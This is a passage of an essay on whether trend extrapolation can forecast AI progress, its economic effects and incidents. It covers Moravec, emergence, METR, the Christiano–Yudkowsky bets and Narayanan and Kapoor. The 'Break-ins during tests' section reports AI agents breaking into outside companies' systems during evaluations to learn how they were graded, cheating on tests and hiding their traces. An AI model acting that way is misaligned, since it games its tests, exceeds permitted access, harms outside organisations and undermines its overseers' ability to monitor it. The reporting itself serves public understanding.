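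Revenue has a much firmer limit. Two more periods of 300-fold growth would multiply it by 90,000. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so any company that starts with more than about $1.3 billion in annual revenue would end up taking in more than the whole world produces. Anthropic already takes in tens of billions, so at that rate it would pass world output in about four years. Lindy's rule gives a three-year trend a 43% chance of lasting four more years and a 33% chance of lasting six. The size of the economy makes the chance of six more years practically zero, but it doesn't show whether growth will slow next year or the year after.

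## What a rising score says about abilities

Even if the line continues for another two years, forecasters still have to work out what the systems at the end of it will be able to do. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that anyone can. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that people often succeed when they take a line that has been steady for many years and extend it for another year or two. But they object that nobody knows which height on the graph corresponds to which ability.

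Soares and Yudkowsky use the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gives to the word that comes next, its loss is the average of −ln p over a long text, and its perplexity is e^loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between ten equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to project, but Soares and Yudkowsky write that nobody can say in advance how well a model with a given perplexity will play chess. People have to run the model to find out. They argue that the same is true of the level at which an AI could kill everyone.

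A single skill is hard to detect from perplexity. If chess moves make up one word in 100,000, a model whose loss on them drops from 3 to 1 may have gone from hopeless to competent at chess, but its overall loss falls by only 0.00002.

Soares and Yudkowsky add that better algorithms can make the graph irrelevant, so in their book they don't try to predict when someone will train an AI with 10²⁷ operations, or what would follow. The objection is weaker for METR's time horizon, because hours of human work are easier to interpret than perplexity. However, the horizons differ greatly between kinds of task.

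### Moravec's two machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the trend in computing costs correctly, but people still argued about what he had predicted. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that a computer would need a billion operations per second to do the work of the retina. He scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations per second for the whole brain. He then plotted the falling cost of computing and predicted that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have that much power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030.

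The curve held up well. Moravec (2004) reports in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over 10 trillion operations per second. Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but both dates are before 2010.

Human-level AI did not arrive around 2010, and Yudkowsky counts this as a failed forecast by Moravec. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote in December 2021, an imagined Moravec predicts strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". That September, Yudkowsky had told Christiano that he probably ignored the 2030 date when he first read Moravec's book, because extending the graph 20 years past the arrival of human-level AI made no sense.

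Christiano thought Moravec had predicted human-level AI for about 2030. In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, he called it uncharitable to read Moravec as predicting 2010, and said the surrounding text suggested a range from 2010 to 2030, with broad error bars. Gwern, also commenting there, thought Moravec treated computing power as something researchers need before they can start, without committing to how long the remaining work would take.

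Moravec's own writings support the later date. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) says that *Mind Children* had predicted humanlike performance from $10,000 personal computers in forty years, which means 2028. That price is ten times the one in the passage Christiano quoted. In a paper from the same year, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for less, so AI research would have to wait until the computing power became affordable.

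Yudkowsky answered that Moravec may have been repairing his argument in 1998, after seeing ten more years pass. Moravec wrote in 2004 that even an AI supercomputer had seemed unlikely to him by the mid-1980s, before the book came out, but he wrote that with hindsight too.

Yudkowsky's criticism of the method is sound on either reading. A fall in price from $10 million to $1,000 is a factor of 10,000, or about 13 halvings, and the book allowed 20 years for it. The choice of machine therefore moved the date by 20 years, and the graph doesn't show which machine to choose. Moravec had made different choices before. In 1978 he thought a crash programme costing billions of dollars might succeed in ten years. Soon afterwards he expected multimillion-dollar computers to succeed in twenty. His predicted date moved from 1988 to about 2000 and then to 2028, largely because he changed his mind about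 how much anyone would pay for one machine.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky describes the date of AGI as the product of three factors. Ignorance of any one of them can ruin the forecast. The first is the available computing power, which people can plot. The second is the state of knowledge about algorithms, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power AGI would require at each level of knowledge, and he thinks people know almost nothing about that.

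The 10 trillion figure left out training, for example. It covers running a mind, which modern developers must first train. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, puts GPT-3's training at about 10²³ operations, which would have taken a machine doing 10 trillion operations per second about 300 years. Moravec had seen part of this by 1998. He had raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion operations per second, and he expected factories to train robots' software on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers. If a robot's computer matched a brain, the factory's machine could have done GPT-3's training in about 12 days.

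### Ten steps in a row

Researchers can more directly measure how loss relates to abilities by training models of different sizes and testing them. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly. At certain tasks, such as reasoning in several steps, models performed no better than chance until they passed some threshold of size or computation, and then they did much better. As *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) explains, researchers call such abilities emergent when extending a scaling law from small models would not have predicted them.

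Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with the same probability, and one mistake spoils the answer. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is the accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy on each step | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
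|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing all ten | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row. A model whose accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70% has made real progress, but its score on the task barely rises. An increase from 80% to 95% adds 49 points to the score. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see, because a model with a 0.6% success rate will get every question wrong on a 100-question test more than half the time.

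*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues saw sharp jumps in accuracy and exact-match scores, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they instead measured the probability that models assigned to each correct word, it followed a smooth and predictable curve.

The reply helps forecasters who can find the finer measure beforehand, but they still have to convert it back into the score that people care about, which magnifies their errors. Suppose a task has ten steps and every step must be right. A forecaster who expects an accuracy of 0.95 on each step, when it is actually 0.90, will predict a score of 60% instead of 35%. For a task of 100 steps, the same mistake changes the forecast from 0.003% to 0.6%. Real tasks are less strict because a system can often notice a mistake and correct it, but forecasters then also have to predict how often it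 will do so.

Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested a different explanation in 2023. In their account, as described in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), a network learns separate skills one at a time, starting with those it needs most often. It may learn each skill abruptly, while the average over all of them improves smoothly. If they are right, some abilities don't improve gradually, even when measured more finely. The smooth curve for loss would then be accurate but of little help in predicting when a network will learn a particular skill.

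Some jumps come from the way people use a model. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. No curve of accuracy against model size would have predicted that improvement, however fine the measure. The report adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

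### Predicting scores from loss

Since 2025, several groups have tested how well researchers can predict a model's results on particular "downstream" tasks, such as answering science questions or writing code. People hope a model will be good at these tasks after it has learned to predict text.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a straight line against training loss only 39% of the time. Changes to the experiment that looked harmless could completely alter the trend. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists other patterns, including tasks on which larger models do worse and tasks on which performance falls before it rises. It concludes that a well-chosen metric removes some of this irregularity but not all of it.

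A task can still be predictable if its scores fit a straight line poorly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) dropped the assumption that all tasks follow one kind of curve and trained a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from the model's past accuracy and its losses on individual words. Its forecasts had an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curves, and the method also worked on families of models not seen in training. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found, without using loss, that scores on several popular benchmarks rise predictably with the training budget.

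These are strong results for ordinary tasks, but an average can hide the few large errors that matter most to someone worried about sudden new abilities. If a method were off by 1 point on each of 64 tasks and by 34 points on each of two others, its average error would still be only 2 points.

Loss is a better guide to abilities when developers keep the training data the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites research which found that models with the same loss on the same data have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. Those abilities may still be hard to predict, but a developer who has tested one such model knows roughly what another will do. When the data change, models with the same loss may have different abilities. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that different data can produce different abilities for the same amount of computation. Developers rarely keep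 their data fixed for long. They also now train models to reason after pretraining, so two models with the same pretraining loss can have very different abilities.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is the most direct attempt to forecast a sudden ability. The researchers studied small models during training, watching for the precursor of an ability whose precursor inside the network they already knew. Over 80 training runs, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the precursor's step, so a precursor at step 10,000 would predict the ability at around step 11,900. This gave a warning of about 15% of the training run. In four evaluations, the ability appeared within the predicted range in 39 of 40 cases. The researchers also built 33 runs in which the ability could not develop, and the correctly designed method raised no false alarms. The loss curve helped to rank the runs but gave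 no advance warning.

The researchers don't claim that this works for the largest models. Nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that people worry about. A leading developer also trains each large model only once, and without comparison runs in which the ability fails to appear, it can't measure how often the warning would be false.

On this evidence, Soares and Yudkowsky overstate the point about chess. A developer with a series of models that were trained on similar data and already play a little chess could probably make a fair forecast of how well the next one will play. Their point is much stronger for abilities that no model has shown, because there are no results to learn the connection from.

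### Tasks on which systems score zero

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil (2025) thinks that extrapolators go wrong mainly on tasks that AI can't yet do. He accepts that extending trends is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at a minimal level. But when every system scores zero on a task, there is no trend to extend, and forecasters tend to assume that future AI will be a better version of the current kind.

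He gives several examples. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on a programmer's ability to write rules for it. They were wrong, because over the following decade neural networks learned many tasks for which nobody had written the rules. Later in the 2010s, some economists described AI as a technology for making predictions, which was what the systems of the time did best. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that did not include programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation. Erdil expects the next decade to add as many new abilities, so he thinks people who look only at present ones will badly underestimate how broad AI will become, including in its economic effects.

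Extending a straight line from a score near zero can greatly underestimate later progress. If a system goes from 0 to 1% in two years, reaching 100% would take another 198 years at that rate. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score covered more than half that distance in about six months. The S-curve behind Epoch AI's index handles such cases better, but it can't be used to estimate the ability of a system that gets every question wrong. A system that scores 0 out of 100 could have a true success rate of 3% or 0.01%. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.5, a system with the lower rate would be about ten months behind one with the higher rate, and a system with no ability at all could be any distance behind.

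Christiano gave a partial answer in the September conversation. He said he would measure performance across a range of difficulties, since scores on the hardest problems don't improve at first. If no system can finish a month-long project, forecasters can follow progress on projects that take an hour or a day. This works when the hard task is a longer or more demanding version of an easier one, but not when it needs an ability that the easier tasks don't test.

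Erdil proposes to start from the brain instead. Since people can do these tasks, he argues that a neural network should be able to do any one of them if developers have:

- about 10¹⁵ operations per second to run it, his figure for the brain;
- about 10²⁴ operations to train it, since a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30;
- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime;
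- a good enough learning algorithm, which must take up much less than 100 megabytes, because the genome is that small, and must take far less than 10⁴⁵ operations to find, because evolution found it.

Erdil thinks developers already have the first three for most tasks and lack only the algorithm. He guesses that they have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations so far, and that the total will grow a thousandfold by 2030. If each further factor of ten up to 10⁴⁵ is equally likely to yield the algorithm, the chance of finding it by 2030 is 3/15, or 20%, starting from 10³⁰, and 3/19, or 16%, starting from 10²⁶. He halves the 20% in case his model is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then says the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

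The approach also leads Erdil to expect that AI will master a task early if there is plenty of data for it and evolution has not given people an especially efficient way of doing it. By that standard, AI should master scientific reasoning before many physical skills. An influential study had instead treated scientific skills as a sign that a job would resist automation.

The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that each factor of ten is equally likely. If each operation were instead equally likely to find the algorithm, the chance by 2030 would be about one in a trillion. That assumption is hardly more sensible, but the gap between the answers shows that the 20% is based on very little knowledge about algorithms. It also isn't clear that most of the computation used so far counts as a search for algorithms, since developers use much of it to train and run models they have already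 designed.

Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely too:

| Estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁶ |
| Erdil, 2025 | 10¹⁵ |

The highest estimate of the brain's computing power is 10,000 times the lowest, a gap that would take another 20 years to cover at the pace in Moravec's 1988 forecast. Yudkowsky doubts that any of these estimates is the right target. Chips perform successive steps far faster than neurons do, and he thinks biology is inefficient at most complicated things, so a skilled designer might need much less computing power than the brain has.

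Forecasters who start from the brain still need trends. Erdil needs one for the growth of computation, and Cotra's biological anchors report needed several. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her assumptions held up well, but her median date for AGI, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late. The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, mostly on the basis of one study of image recognition, but the later estimate is 200% a year. Because of this and smaller errors, her forecast had effective computation growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

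Erdil's examples all involve people who expected too little of AI, but forecasters who reason from the brain can also expect too much. In a 1998 preface, Moravec matched the rising power of computers to the brains of lizards, mice, monkeys and people, and predicted a new generation of robots each decade. He admitted in the same preface that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 never appeared, but he still expected the first generation, with a lizard's sense of space, to include capable multipurpose robots by 2010. No such robots were on sale by then. Erdil's rule about the order of tasks would have helped him, because evolution has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years.

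## Whether steady progress makes events predictable

Even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities would not show how people will use them. Firms may ignore a useful system for years, or deploy it before anyone has made sure it is safe. Some of the people who disagree most about AI's future start from the same observation, that institutions keep out much useful technology.

### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and divide AI's spread into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly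 but find sudden economic effects implausible.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety concerns limit how quickly AI is adopted. The two had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, because complex models can fail in ways their developers don't notice. For example, the health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

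Organisations also take time to change. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely affected productivity. Factories gained a lot from them only after owners reorganised their buildings, jobs and training around production lines. Safety requirements can also slow progress. Self-driving cars improved through a cycle of driving, collecting data and driving better, similar to the self-play that AlphaZero used to master a game in only hours. The cars took more than two decades because each round had to be safe on real roads.

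Yudkowsky started from much the same premise in his 2021 argument about regulators. In the first conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano, he pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, unlike the first AlphaFold, was good enough to start replacing other ways of working out protein shapes, but that neither had much affected the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow institutions will give people time to adapt, whereas Yudkowsky thought they would keep the economy looking ordinary until an AI could get around them, by which time it would be too late.

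Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky about whether AI could ever act without the institutions' permission. Narayanan and Kapoor say the limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also expect that in most areas, people working with AI will keep up with AI working alone. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could start its own economy.

Suppose that AI's ability doubles every year, while institutions let its effect on the economy grow by only 20% a year. In one version they stay in control. In the other, AI can bypass them once its ability reaches 64:

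| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Effect if institutions stay in control | 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Effect if AI can bypass them | 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 64 | 128 |

The two economies are identical for five years, so economic statistics from those years can't settle the argument. If AI can bypass the institutions, its effect grows about 26-fold in year 6. If the institutions had let the effect grow by 50% a year, the jump would have been only about eightfold. Slow adoption is therefore reassuring only if there is already reason to rule out a bypass. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the related objection that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies.

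Gradual effects can also be hard to foresee. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's abilities are easier to predict than its social effects. AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers. Many people also expected AI to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor think has not happened. They tell readers who ask about 2027 that it will look much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035.

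### AI at work

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share saying yes rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. If the share keeps rising in a straight line, it will reach half of all firms in early 2031. If it follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, it will reach half in late 2029. Either date fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account much better than it fits a sudden transformation.

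The leading developers' revenue has grown far faster than the Census adoption figure. Anthropic's had been doubling every 4.4 months, a rate that implies about 3.5-fold growth in eight months. If its number of customers rose only in line with the Census figure, the average customer would have to spend nearly three times as much. Anthropic also sells abroad and may have taken customers from rivals, so this calculation is only illustrative, but it shows that use can change a lot while the adoption figure stays nearly flat.

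Narayanan and Kapoor had insisted on this distinction for the opposite reason. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, so they argued that the headline figure exaggerated adoption. By 2026 the headline figure understated the change. However, spending doesn't measure what buyers got for their money.

Software should be an easy case for AI, since Cotra had named it among the industries that regulators mostly leave alone. In September 2026 MIT Sloan reported a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. That is roughly what would happen if writing code had been 36% of the work behind a release, AI made it 2.8 times as fast, and nothing else changed:

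1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3.

On those assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%. For a larger increase, the rest of the work would have to become faster too, and people would have to want the extra software.

He and colleagues looked at one of the other steps in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). They followed a company with a "2x" mandate for its developers, who came to submit about 90% of their pull requests with AI as the author. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another developer normally checks before it goes in. The number of requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If all these comparisons start from early 2025, every 100 requests at the start became:

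| | Early 2025 | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. Requests from AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar burden in an analysis of 278,790 review conversations elsewhere, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code.

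The company got past the bottleneck by changing its rules. It began sending requests through AI review and automatic approval, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A manager can drop a review requirement in an afternoon, much faster than the years it takes to fix a chip shortage, and no chart of AI's abilities shows when that will happen. Changes in product design can have the same effect. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, hardly anyone used reasoning models for nearly a year after their release, but use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use one.

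### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Hugging Face said, "This one was different from anything we had handled before" (Fadilpašić, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Google later confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May (Willison).

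Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If every run carried that risk independently, a developer would have a 2% chance of at least one incident in 1,000 runs, 19% in 10,000 and 88% in 100,000. Steady growth in testing can therefore make such an incident very likely without showing which run will cause it. The risks weren't independent, though. The same testing firm, Irregular, ran the test of Gemini and was involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. One weakness in a shared test environment can expose thousands of runs at once, so incidents tend to come in clusters.

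A better estimate would separate three causes:

expected incidents = runs × share of runs with a gap in containment × chance that the agents exploit the gap.

The number of runs grows with the industry, and the chance that an agent exploits a gap grows with its abilities. The share of runs with a gap depends on how careful people are, which has no trend line. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

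They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in some fields, including cybersecurity. Epoch AI's general index stayed close to its trend line throughout 2026, but its article on the July incident and the consequences for security said that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol "seem like a break in the trend". Someone following only the general index would have had no particular reason to expect trouble that summer.

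### Kind, date and form

Forecasters had widely expected something of this kind. In October 2024, Metaculus showed a 95% chance that before 2033 an AI would be reported to have independently gained unauthorised access to another computer system. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* stood at 88% in April 2025. Three months later, Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* stood at 89%, but forecasters deserve less credit for that number because the question was so broad that a chatbot advising people to skip security updates would have counted.

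The forecasters did worse on the date. In July 2025, the median forecast of the 14 people who had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) was July 2028. By November, 16 people had answered and the median was November 2028, so it had moved back by about as many months as had passed. They gave only a 25% chance that an AI would gain such access before April 2027. If the break-ins of 2026 meet the question's criteria, they came well before most of these forecasters expected.

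The forecasts of kind and date could both have been sincere, because 95% by 2033 is compatible with very different dates. Two simple assumptions about how the risk changes after October 2024 give:

| Risk per month | Chance before 2033 | Median date | Chance by mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 95% | September 2026 | 47% |
| Starts at zero and rises steadily | 95% | September 2028 | 13% |

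The second row is close to what the forecasters said in 2025. It is a reasonable view for someone who expects AI's abilities to improve steadily, but it made the summer of 2026 look fairly safe. Short-range forecasts did no better at predicting when the event would happen. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) gave a 5% chance for the last three weeks of 2024, and the event did not happen then. If that rate had stayed constant, the median date would have been in the autumn of 2025.

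The Rogue Replication Timeline, a variant of *AI 2027*, was close on when the first rogue AIs would appear but wrong about what they would be like. It had them appear in mid-2026 after the open release of capable models, copy themselves to about 100,000 instances by November, and mostly try to earn money. The real agents were running in a developer's own test and acted to get a better score.

Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* cites earlier evidence of that motive: METR had caught models cheating on tests in 2025, and telling them not to cheat had a negligible effect. Earlier cheating had mostly stayed inside the organisation running the test. A forecaster who considered this record alongside agents' growing abilities could have anticipated an attack on outsiders, though the article makes the connection only after the attack.

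Yudkowsky was right in 2021 that trouble might start inside the company developing an AI. In one of his illustrations, an AI used only inside DeepMind secretly built a version of itself elsewhere on the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, but they now say they paid too little attention to development and testing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar criticism of policy in Fortune (2026), arguing that tests before a public release don't account for how extensively companies already use their newest systems.

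But Yudkowsky had also argued that an AI able to hide only 95% of what its actions meant would not act, because it would not want to get caught. The agents of 2026 acted anyway and hid their traces badly. These incidents don't refute him, because he was describing an AI that understood its situation and planned far ahead. They show that less capable agents can cause trouble without such planning, and that people may get warnings he did not account for.

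### How people reacted

Christiano's 2018 essay predicted that strange things would already be happening before incredibly powerful AI arrived, and that everyone would probably be alarmed. Yudkowsky replied that governments were alarmed by COVID-19 but still let drug regulators work at a leisurely pace. He also thought that reactions could jump even when events did not. He said that if someone had flown a small plane into a building before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the world's response would have been less than a tenth as large as its response to those attacks.

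The reactions in 2026 gave each of them some support. OpenAI paused some training in August and again in September, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Few forecasts had covered decisions of this kind. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* gave a 66% chance of a shutdown over power-seeking behaviour, but that is a different event, and its deadline is decades away.

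Governments moved less decisively. The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. A forecaster could therefore have predicted alarm correctly and still been wrong about how the law would respond.

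Narayanan and Kapoor think the incidents support their view that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still far from causing serious harm. They call the public reaction fierce but say it is not yet clear whether companies will change. The warning came later than their view suggests. Anthropic found its three incidents only when it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face break-in, and Google's dated from May but became public after its rivals' disclosures. If developers can overlook agents that hide badly, the known incidents are weak evidence of how soon they would notice agents that hide well.

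## How forecasts made by each method have turned out

Forecasts that people recorded before they knew the result are the best test of either method. Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to produce some in 2021, but they took weeks to find a single bet.

### Why a bet was hard to find

Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on the economic value of language models in two, five or ten years, or on benchmark scores, robotics, wages, or anything else Yudkowsky chose. A bet requires two people to give the same event different probabilities, and Yudkowsky had no rival forecast to offer. He already agreed about Moore's law, and he said he could match any other trend extrapolation by asking a superforecaster. Both men started with standard forecasting practice, which is to look up how often something has happened and to follow existing trends unless there is a specific reason not to.

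Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upward, so Cotra suggested betting on how many in a collection would do so. Suppose there are 20 benchmarks, and Yudkowsky expects five to break upward within three years while Christiano expects two. A contract that pays $100 per break is worth $500 to Yudkowsky and $200 to Christiano, so Yudkowsky should be happy to buy it from Christiano for $350. But if they first check how often benchmarks have broken upward before, and both settle on three, they will both value the contract at $300 and have no reason to trade it.

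Yudkowsky foresaw this problem in a later conversation with Christiano and Cotra. He imagined pointing out that AI was taking less and less time to go from human level to far beyond it. Christiano would then offer to bet that this trend would continue, and Yudkowsky would have to protest, "No that is MY trend".

Yudkowsky first raised stock options as a challenge to Christiano. He argued that if Christiano expected smooth behaviour, he should sell options on sharp moves cheaply, but that Christiano would surely want the market price for them. Cotra replied that Christiano's view gave him no reason to value those options below the market price, since he trusted market prices more than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky answered that the future should then behave like that market, with the same wild swings.

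An option that pays $100 in a crash with a 2% chance of happening might sell for $3, because people especially want money in a crash. A seller who agrees with the 2% figure has no reason to accept $1. To sell at that price, Christiano would have to believe that crashes were much rarer than other traders thought, and his view of technology did not imply that. He did offer better than market odds on sharp rises. This puzzled Yudkowsky, since Christiano expected the world economy to take off, but Christiano said he had already bet on that by buying shares in AI companies.

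Cotra also proposed betting on MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. She was surprised that Yudkowsky would not bet on it improving faster than Christiano expected, or on six such benchmarks if one was too risky. Yudkowsky first wanted to know that Christiano's default forecast would differ from his own. Nine months later the best score on MATH was 50%, so Yudkowsky had probably turned down a winning bet.

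The two men could not agree on odds, so they described events that would make them doubt their own views. Christiano said he would be surprised if one clever idea improved results more than spending four times as much on computation, and more surprised in larger fields. He then checked the paper that introduced the transformer. Its reported gains were equivalent to using about 100 times as much computation for English-to-German translation and about 10 times as much for English-to-French. He said this surprised him, but he kept his prediction. He said it would be "a significant strike" against him if DeepMind achieved a tenfold gain over Google's other researchers in translation the next year.

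Yudkowsky said that spending more than $50 billion on one model would fit Christiano's view slightly better than his own, and that spending $10 trillion would fit it far better, perhaps by a factor of 20. He also expected occasional upward breaks from the trend when new algorithms as important as the transformer appeared. Progress on Epoch AI's index sped up after reasoning models arrived, which fits that expectation, but he gave no date or number for it, and Christiano had never ruled out such breaks.

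Christiano and Yudkowsky did no better when they argued over EfficientZero that November. Christiano again offered to settle the disagreement by making predictions, and Yudkowsky complained that Christiano spent too little time describing concrete events that would or would not fit his view.

### The Olympiad bet

They finally agreed on a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students have two sessions to solve six problems worth seven points each. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could earn a gold medal under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano later treated that forecast as exactly 16%. An existing challenge also required developers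 to publish the AI's code before the contest, but Yudkowsky had rejected that condition because he was forecasting whether the ability would exist.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. A copy of the prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, shows that the deadline was ambiguous. Christiano and Yudkowsky had both at times spoken of the end of 2025, and Christiano had put the chance of a gold by then below 4% before he looked at past problems and medal thresholds. The July result met either deadline, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

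Christiano had also given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem in any of those years. To prevent arguments, he defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases problem 3 would count. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only a handful of contestants had managed. Problem 3 counted that year, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and AlphaProof did not solve it. AlphaProof had also needed up to three days for some problems. In 2025 neither winning system solved problem 6, so this forecast held up.

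A former medallist had warned in the comments that a gold medal might be weak evidence that an AI could solve the hardest problems. He thought a specialised program could have scored 35 points in the 2015 contest without coming close to solving problem 6, which was combinatorics. The 2025 systems also scored 35 points and missed problem 6, again a combinatorics problem, although they were general language models rather than specialised programs.

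One result can shift the balance between two forecasters only by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it:

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| No gold by 2025 | 92% | 84% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |

Someone who had considered the two men equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Someone who had favoured Christiano by 3 to 1 should still favour him by 3 to 2. Christiano measured the stakes in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit from a gold medal and to lose about an eighth of a bit without one. Even if 16% was exactly right, he could expect to gain only

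0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits

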